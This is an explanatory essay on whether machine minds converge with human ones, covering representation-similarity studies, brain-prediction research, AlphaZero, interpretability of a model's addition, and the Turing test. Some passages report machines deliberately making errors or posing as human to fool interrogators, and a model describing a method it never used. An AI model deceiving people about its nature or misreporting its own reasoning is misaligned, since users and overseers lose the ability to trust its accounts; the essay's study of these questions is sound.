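Researchers can test whether a language model groups objects, does sums and uses words as people do, though nobody can yet test whether it has experiences. Karpathy expects minds with different origins to be different, because natural selection and training reward different things. The opposite prediction is that minds facing the same world will move towards the same solutions, wherever they started, because there may be only a few good ways to think. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have much the same shape, although dolphins descend from four-legged land animals, because few other shapes move through water so well.

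### Animals that became clever separately

Intelligence evolved separately in some distantly related animals, which allows a similar comparison. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. The ancestors of crows and apes separated about 320 million years ago, long before either line had large brains.

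Crows and apes nevertheless solve many of the same problems. New Caledonian crows trim twigs into hooks and use them to pull grubs out of dead wood, and chimpanzees strip stems to fish for termites. Scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, move their food if another bird saw them hide it, but mainly if they have stolen food themselves. In 2004 the psychologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that crows and apes both reason about causes, adapt to new situations, imagine things that are not in front of them and plan ahead. They suggested that similar pressures produced these abilities, since both groups live in complicated societies and eat food that is hard to find.

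A crow's brain weighs about ten grams and lacks the six-layered neocortex of mammals, so a region with a different structure does similar work. The octopus nervous system is even less like ours. More than half of its roughly 500 million nerve cells are in the arms, which can grasp objects without instructions from the brain. Octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes, and some carry coconut shells for shelter. But most live alone and die within a year or two, so they have neither the long childhood nor the culture that seems to have mattered so much in our lineage.

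These animals are more alike in what they can do than in how their brains work or how they live. This partly supports convergence, but researchers have mostly looked for abilities that people value, and an octopus may have others that nobody has thought to test. All three groups also have nerve cells, bodies to feed and predators to avoid. A language model has none of these, so it is a harder test of convergence.

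### The platonic representation hypothesis

When a neural network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. Things that the network treats as similar get similar lists, so the lists for two photographs of horses will usually be closer to each other than the lists for a horse and a teapot. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations become more alike, even if one network was trained only on pictures and another only on text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, pictures and text are like different shadows of one world, and a good enough network recovers the structure of that world from either.

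Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. A representation that works for a thousand tasks has to satisfy more constraints than one that works for ten, so fewer representations are suitable. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also worked out the mathematics for a simplified world, using a network that learns which things tend to occur together. Suppose beaches appear in 1% of scenes and umbrellas in 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.1%, that is five times as often as chance predicts. In the simplified world, the similarity the network learns between two things is the logarithm of this ratio, plus a constant. If every scene has exactly one picture and one caption, the ratio is five whether we count pictures or captions, so a network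 trained on either would learn the same similarities.

In a real example, Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and did the same for colour words in text. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as human colour vision does, although the second used only text. But most pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. It is hard to photograph the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully captures a total solar eclipse.

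To test the hypothesis on whole networks, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model picked the ten most similar images, and a language model picked the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. If three of those captions belonged to the chosen images, the image scored 0.3. The overall score was the average across all images, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models matched vision models more closely, with scores of up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 out of 1 is a strong match with some noise or a weak match with a lot left to explain.

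Acting in a world may also lead to similar representations. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) describes a simulated agent that learned to carry out instructions by copying demonstrations. Its representations matched those of some language models nearly as well as language models match one another. However, the instructions were in ordinary language, so the agent did not learn these representations from action alone.

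### When similarity scores mislead

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons other than what they have learned. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the best of 900 scores will be fairly high even if the networks are unrelated. Many of the scores also rise when layers represent each example with a longer list of numbers and there are too few examples.

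The remedy is to shuffle the captions among the images, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. Only a score above the level that shuffled captions normally reach counts as a match. After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of examples. Networks still matched in which examples were close neighbours, but not in how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

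Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly crude. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a sports car might be a bus because there is no other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the match between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a larger collection, the sports car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car at the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car at any angle.

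When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the match between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the difference. Among newer language models, better results on tests of reasoning and knowledge also no longer came with a closer match to vision models. Koepke and colleagues borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world. For example, a tick's world consists largely of warmth, and a bat's of echoes.

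Another difficulty is that neural networks are not independent of one another in the way that crows and octopuses are. Nearly all language models are transformers trained on much the same text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used a common measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare language models before and after training. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their high score must come from their design or from the measure itself. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing. The comparison doesn't show that training makes models less alike, though, because Gröger and colleagues found that network size inflates scores on some measures, including this one.

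The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks that learn from the same world develop similar main categories. People learn from both pictures and words, as do many recent models, so the gap between a model trained only on images and one trained only on text may be larger than the gap between people and models trained on both.

### Comparing models with brains

A match with human brains would be better evidence of convergence, since nobody designed the brain. To test for one, researchers scan people's brains while they listen to a story, then run the same story through a language model. They use some of the recordings to train a program to predict brain activity from the model's internal numbers, then test its predictions on stories left out of the training. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) does this with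 recordings that include 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of 25 such studies, uses the platonic hypothesis to make predictions about brains. If the hypothesis is correct and brains share the common representation, larger models should match brains better, and so should models trained on pictures as well as text. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) tested 15 models on brain regions that respond consistently to a concept in different forms, such as words and pictures. All 15 showed a statistically significant match. The models predicted brain responses better in areas that responded more consistently to a concept, even areas that respond little to language.

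Other studies compare the judgments of people and models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million choices of the odd one out in small sets drawn from 1,854 objects. Someone shown a cat, a dog and a hammer will probably pick the hammer. The choices came from people and from two 2023 models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They used these choices to work out which qualities each seemed to use, such as whether something is an animal. The qualities identified for the models closely resembled the human ones and also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

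A language model can predict brain activity without resembling the brain in any deep way. Speech has pauses, common words and a regular rhythm, and these affect both a listener's brain and a model's numbers. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) reanalysed three sets of brain recordings with stricter controls. One control shifted the model's numbers in time, so that they no longer matched the words people were hearing. Another used random numbers that changed at a similar pace. The real numbers predicted brain activity better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but in none of them did they also beat the best control. All 146 of Jia's overall verdicts were negative.

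Jia's method can detect a real match. In one set of recordings, brain activity from one session matched activity from another in 744 of 864 comparisons. But in another set, recordings from different people did not pass as a group either, so a model could fail there and still be as much like a person's brain as another person's brain is. Jia does not present the result as a general verdict on language models. The result is a good reason to distrust brain-prediction scores from studies without such controls, but weak evidence that models do not resemble brains at all.

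### Chess without human teachers

Language models learn by imitating human text, so when their judgments resemble ours, the resemblance may come from that text. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a better test of whether machines come to think as people do, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without data from human games.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could predict the values of many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network. These concepts became predictable around the same time as its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Nothing in the training rewarded humanlike play, so this is some of the best evidence that a shared problem can lead different minds to similar ideas. But chess is much simpler than the world and leaves less room for different approaches.

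The resemblance may also weaken deeper inside a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which matter most to how well it plays. The deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or might use different ones.

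Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with weaker ones it had considered, and searched for a pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger in the preferred one. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if this version improved on new examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they discarded concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

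Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts without being told what they were. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
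| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural move that brought a bishop towards the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Each part of the plan was familiar, but people would rarely combine them because they learn early to protect the queen.

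The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much they learned about these particular concepts. They may have just started to look for stranger moves, and some of the later puzzles may have been easier. Still, the study suggests that a machine can have useful ideas that human experts find unfamiliar but can understand.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A machine and a person may reach the same answer in different ways. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a substitute network that approximates the model's activity using "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing.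 They could then trace how features influenced one another and the answer.

The model adds 36 and 59 using two calculations that run at the same time. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a 6 plus a 9 gives a number that ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two calculations together give the right answer.

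When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the same internal features were active as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanation imitates those in its training text, while gradient descent shaped the features that do the sum.

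People often misdescribe their own thinking too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair furthest to the right more often than any other, then said they had chosen it for its quality. People adding in their heads also use rough estimates and memorized sums of single digits, as the model does. The clearest difference is that a person who describes carrying the 1 has usually done it at some point, while the model may have learned to describe a method it never uses.

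The features for adding a 6 and a 9 also work in text that isn't about arithmetic. In one case, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To find the year of publication, it had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. One of these features helped it reach 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model wrote 1998. It had apparently learned a general way to add, not just a list of sums.

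Some of the model's other methods look more familiar. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. In about half of the poems they examined, the model chose possible rhymes before beginning the line that would end with them. These examples may not be typical, because the researchers' method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the most interesting cases to describe.

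### Concepts of touch and movement

A model trained only on text can learn that roses smell sweet, but it cannot smell them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much this limitation affects a model's concepts. They had four language models rate about 4,442 words, using the same instructions given to the thousands of people who had rated them in two earlier projects. Some of the rated qualities were general, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing a word refers to is. Others were how much people experience it through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body. For each quality, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's ratings less than another person's did. The table counts the qualities for which they found no evidence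 that the model agreed less.

| Model | General qualities (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is easier to meet than it looks. People's individual ratings vary a lot, so a model whose ratings are close to the average can agree with each person better than people agree with one another. The ease of the standard doesn't readily explain the decline from left to right, because the same standard applied throughout. Xu and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because people write less about movements than about other aspects of things, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

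GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities most closely related to vision. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. The companies had changed other things about the models, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of pictures, and all four models are now old. But the results suggest that part of the difference between models and people came from the models' training data, and that developers can reduce it by giving models more kinds of data.

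### Moravec's paradox and uneven abilities

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has improved animal vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless even though they require a great deal of computation. Abstract reasoning, he thought, evolved recently and people do it slowly and badly, so machines can match them more easily.

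The paradox now holds only in part. Machines recognise faces and transcribe speech very well, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The best language models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Yet robots still have trouble tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, which a ten-year-old can do. A teenager can also learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, while companies developing driverless cars needed millions of miles of driving data.

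Training data explains at least part of this as well as Moravec's account does. Mathematicians publish their proofs, but hardly anyone writes down how hard to grip a wet glass. A computer can check a proof automatically, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems. A robot learning to wash dishes has to practise in real time, and it breaks some of them. Huh and colleagues also noted that robotics hardware is expensive and slow, which limits the amount and variety of training data. If a lack of data is the main obstacle, better simulations and more robots should reduce it, and how long ago a skill evolved will be a poor guide to how long it takes to automate.

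The paradox may also seem more general than it is, because examples that fit it are more memorable than those that don't. Finding the way out of a simple maze, for instance, is easy for both people and machines, and forecasting the weather a month ahead is hard for both. We also call machines' abilities uneven because we treat our own as the standard. Measured against a machine's abilities, ours would look uneven too, since we can catch a ball in the wind but most of us can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in our heads.

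### Which differences shrink as models improve?

The gap in ability between machines and people has narrowed fastest in work with words or symbols. Models' knowledge about the senses has also become more humanlike as they have learned from pictures. Progress has been slower in physical skill and in learning from little experience. It is less clear whether better models also come to organise their ideas as people do.

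Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested this with abstract words such as "justice", which refer to things that can't be seen or touched. In one task, 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how closely words relate to qualities such as emotion, colour and morality. In another, the models listed whatever came to mind for a word, as people had done in earlier experiments. The researchers sorted these answers into categories such as feelings, social life and verbal associations, then correlated the mix for each word with the human mix. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

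| Task | Best model compared with people | People compared with people | Did larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating words on qualities the researchers named | 0.76 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Listing whatever came to mind (first experiment) | 0.37 | 0.97 | Not reliably |

A second listing experiment gave a similar result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The models offered too many verbal associations and too few feelings. Models from different companies also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The researchers used a model to sort the answers, but sorting some by hand made very little difference.

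The models therefore seem to contain information about what matters to people about a word like "justice", but they don't use it in the same way unless prompted to. In some models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features related to the senses and social life, and strengthening these features produced more sensory or social answers. Part of the gap might come from the models answering in the style of a helpful assistant, in which case a persona prompt could narrow it. Developers have also had little reason to close the gap, because neither users nor automatic tests reward a model for responding with what a person would think of first.

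## What can the Turing test show about a mind unlike ours?

The Turing test measures only whether a machine can pass for a person, so a machine that thinks well but differently may do badly, as Turing realised. The interrogator can ask about anything and, depending on the questions, may or may not notice that a word like "justice" has different associations for a language model than for a person.

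### Turing's rules and Turing's prediction

Three people play the first version of the imitation game that Turing described in 1950. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and asks typed questions to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, so he may invent a feminine hairstyle if asked about his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

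That comparison is Turing's criterion, and it has no fixed pass mark or time limit. Most later versions drop the question of sex and ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person. The computer scientists Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), object that Turing never changed the rules, so the machine should still pretend to be a woman. But Turing later restated the question with a man in the woman's role, which fits the usual version better.

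Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of roughly a billion bits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. These figures belong only to the prediction, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, though people often treat them as the criterion for passing. If men fooled interrogators in 45% of games, a machine that fooled interrogators in 30% would fulfil the prediction but fall well short of the criterion.

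Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might have similar trouble pretending to be a man. It might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and yet is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game well.

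With this reply, Turing accepted that the game might miss some thinking machines. One success would still be enough to answer his main opponents, who believed that no machine could ever think. The reply is less useful for recognising a mind unlike ours, because such a mind may think well and never succeed at the game.

### Why passing and failing show different things

A machine that reasons better than any person could still fail the Turing test if it made no effort to seem human. It might instantly multiply two eight-digit numbers, or give expert answers about Icelandic tax law and Zulu grammar, though hardly anyone is an expert in both. It might also say yes when the interrogator asks whether it is a machine. These replies would identify it as a machine without showing any lack of intelligence.

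To pass, the machine would have to hide what it can do. In Turing's sample conversation, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine could deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to confuse the interrogator. Hayes and Ford describe a program that won the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test, and that sometimes mistyped a word and then corrected it at human typing speed.

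A machine can also pass the test without thinking as people do. It needs to work out what a person would say next and say it, but it can use any method to do so. Pretraining gives language models a lot of practice at this. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, it did not use the method taught in school, but it later described that method when explaining its answer. The explanation would have sounded human to an interrogator.

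| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks much as people do | An ordinary person chatting about the weekend | A woman in the Loebner competition, whom some judges took for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs |
| Thinks quite differently | A language model that predicts what a person would say | A brilliant machine that answers instantly and admits what it is |

People fail the test fairly often. In the games described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators judged real people to be human only 66% of the time. The verdict alone doesn't show which row of the table a witness belongs in, so the transcript is usually more informative. It can show whether a machine failed because of a real weakness, such as losing track of an argument, or only because it multiplied too fast.

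### Should engineers aim at imitation?

Hayes and Ford argue that, because the game rewards concealment, engineers who tried to win it would produce an "artificial con artist". The machine would have to think constantly about the impression it was making, which has little to do with what most people want from a computer. They compare this with the history of flight, in which early inventors copied the wings and tails of birds, but progress became rapid once engineers stopped doing so and treated lift, power and steering as separate problems. Nobody considers an aeroplane a failure because it cannot land on a branch as a bird can.

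Hayes and Ford also criticize the game as an experiment. It is designed to find no difference, so an interrogator who finds none may simply have asked the wrong questions. They add that it cannot measure partial progress, since a man who sounded unfeminine in 10% of his replies would almost always lose. This second criticism is too strong, because Turing's prediction includes a success rate and a time limit. Researchers can use either to measure progress, though they would be measuring progress in deception.

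The history of language models partly contradicts Hayes and Ford. The most versatile machines so far came from training networks to imitate human writing, and the specialised systems that Hayes and Ford praised never matched that range. But developers used imitation to give their models the abilities found in human text. They reward correct answers even when few people could have found them, and they do not then teach their models to add slowly or misspell words. Hayes and Ford seem to have underestimated imitation as a training method, but they were probably right that it makes a poor goal.

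### A machine that looks up its replies

In his reply, Turing assumes that a machine that plays the game well enough must be thinking. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), tried to refute this by describing a machine that plays perfectly but does not think.

People can type only so much in an hour-long Turing test, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine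 "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Nobody could build this machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour has room for 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies.

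His reply works against that definition, but it matters much less if passing is only treated as evidence of intelligence, because no real machine could pass a long test by Block's method. Even the largest language model is far too small to hold such a list, so it must calculate nearly all of its replies from something much more compact.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition so that sensible replies count as intelligence only if the machine produces them without a search that grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because intelligence would then depend partly on what happens inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's use of language is enough to show it lacks intelligence.

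Block thought that a mind could be intelligent even if it worked differently from ours. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, although psychologists discover that their minds process information very differently from ours. He thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent. The problem with the look-up machine is that its processing is too simple, not that it works differently from ours.

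According to Block, interrogators may mistakenly reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style, or mistakenly accept a very simple program. His example of such a program is Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from 1966, which picked key words out of the user's sentences and turned them into questions.

### What a demanding conversation can show

The best defence of the test relies on a long conversation with a clever interrogator. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which can reveal whether somebody understands a subject or has only memorised it. In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator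 objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

To keep this up, the witness has to combine knowledge of poetry, weather, novels and people's feelings in ways nobody prepared. An interrogator could also invent a card game on the spot, explain the rules and start to play. Hours of such questions would show much more than five minutes of small talk. A machine that coped with them would have shown that it can learn, reason and adapt, however strange its methods.

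The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares the test with how we judge whether other people have minds. We cannot observe their minds, but we believe they have them because they are indistinguishable from us in all relevant respects. It would be inconsistent to ignore the same evidence in a machine. However, Harnad thinks that written conversation covers too little of what people can do, and that manipulating symbols is not enough for having a mind. The case for the test is therefore stronger for intelligence than for experience, since a machine can learn from human writing how people describe pain, whether or not it feels any.

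### A teddy bear called Flugly

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that only a being that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. The island's philosophers decide that any machine they can't tell from a seagull on a radar screen can fly. Helicopters, jets and even bats would fail this test. French thought the Turing test was a test for thinking like a person, just as the philosophers' test was for flying like a seagull.

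French expected machines to fail because they lack the associations that people build up over a lifetime, mostly without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". An interrogator could measure how quickly each witness recognises such words.

Another method is to ask for ratings from 0 to 10, such as how well a made-up word would work as a name. "Flugblogs" would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, partly because it sounds like "ugh" and "blob". "Flugly" might suit a child's teddy bear, because it resembles "snugly" and "cuddly", but not a glamorous film star. Questions about everyday words work too. French would rate dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places, because children hide in piles of them, although no definition of dry leaves mentions this. The interrogator would first ask ordinary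 people 50 to 100 such questions, then ask both witnesses the same questions and choose as human the one whose answers were closer to the average.

Some associations depend on the shape of the body. French imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have a very different experience of long trousers and crowded corridors. A questioner could expose it by asking enough questions, although the position of its eyes has nothing to do with intelligence. French also thought that banning such questions would not help, because any good test of intelligence must include questions about analogies and categories, and people use the same associations to answer those.

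### Can a machine get experience from text?

French believed that only a human life could supply these associations. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tested this with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. For each proposed owner of the name "Flugly", he calculated what proportion of the pages about that kind of owner had a capitalised word beginning with "Flu" nearby. He then converted these proportions into ratings from 1 to 10.

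| Owner of the name | Pages about this kind of owner | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous actress | 12,216 | 1 | 1 |
| Accountant in a film | 21,682 | 4 | 2 |
| Teddy bear | 508,833 | 421 | 10 |

French had also thought the name awful for an actress and perfectly suitable for a teddy bear. But the evidence is weak, because the ratings for the actress and the accountant are based on only five pages. Turney's method also gives the lowest proportion a 1 and the highest a 10, however close they are, and many of the teddy bears were presumably called Fluffy. Even so, a crude program with no experience of teddy bears had found some sign of the association in text. Turney still agreed with French that the test is too centred on people.

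*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) questions whether a program that depends on so much human writing counts as disembodied. It has no body, but it can draw on the reports of millions of people who have one. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) made a similar point using the example of priests, who can advise couples about marriage without having married. He accepted that vast records of human life might let computers answer many questions they once could not.

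French nevertheless expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future, because interrogators could still ask about quirks of the body. For example, if you put your palms together with the fingers spread, fold the two middle fingers down until their knuckles touch, and try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers in turn, the ring fingers will not part. A person can discover this in seconds, but a machine without hands has to get it from text or infer it from anatomy. Now that French has published this trick, it may well be in a language model's training data, but he expected interrogators to find thousands of others.

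Language models also expose a weakness in French's scoring. People have individual tastes, so a model that predicts the average rating could come closer to it than a real person does, and the interrogator would then mistake the machine for the human. A careful interrogator would now have to be suspicious of answers that are too typical. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related problem, that models imitating particular people can match a population without matching the individual.

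French's claim that human associations can come only from living a human life now looks wrong, since language models have learned many of them from text. But he may still be right that enough questions would expose a machine. When researchers compared models with people, the two differed most in concepts of movement and in associations with abstract words. Those models had not been told to pass as human, though, and a persona prompt might reduce the differences.

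Even small differences could matter in a long test. Suppose each question has a 55% chance of pointing to the real person, independently of the others. An interrogator who follows the majority would be right about 59% of the time with five questions and about 84% of the time with 100.

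## Have machines passed the Turing test, and by what means?

Language models have passed the usual short form of the Turing test, but only after researchers told them what sort of person to imitate. The first strong evidence came out in March 2025.

### Five-minute games

That evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The study recruited 126 psychology students at one university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine. The machine replied after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness was human, how confident they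 were and why. Participants played 1,023 rounds in total, and a typical conversation had only eight messages.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 both with and without a persona prompt. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, the 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Random guessing would have produced a rate of 50%.

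| Machine | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 fooled interrogators often enough over all games to fulfil Turing's prediction, which requires a machine to do so only 30% of the time. Jones and Bergen set a higher standard, that interrogators must do no better than guessing. Both models met it with a persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people.

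Inattentive interrogators would also do no better than guessing, so the study included ELIZA to check whether they were paying attention. Interrogators picked the real person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so most of them must have been paying some attention.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which participants had to talk for 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, and used the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The evidence that GPT-5 did better than real people, rather than equally well, is borderline. LLaMa-3.1 had scored 65% with online participants in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but they still did no better than chance against it.

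A smaller experiment in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result. The researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, and predicted that judges would beat chance. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. This is weak evidence that the judges could not pick out the person, because even if they could do so 65% of the time, an experiment with so few games would fail to detect it about half the time.

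### What the persona prompt changed

Even the basic prompt, which had no persona, told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also gave them recent news and facts that the other players would know, such as how much the study paid. The persona prompt added a character, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The instructions quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* describe someone who types too fast, spells badly, mostly avoids capitals and punctuation, and prefers a word or two to a full sentence. The character is also bad at maths, doesn't know much and makes little effort to convince anybody.

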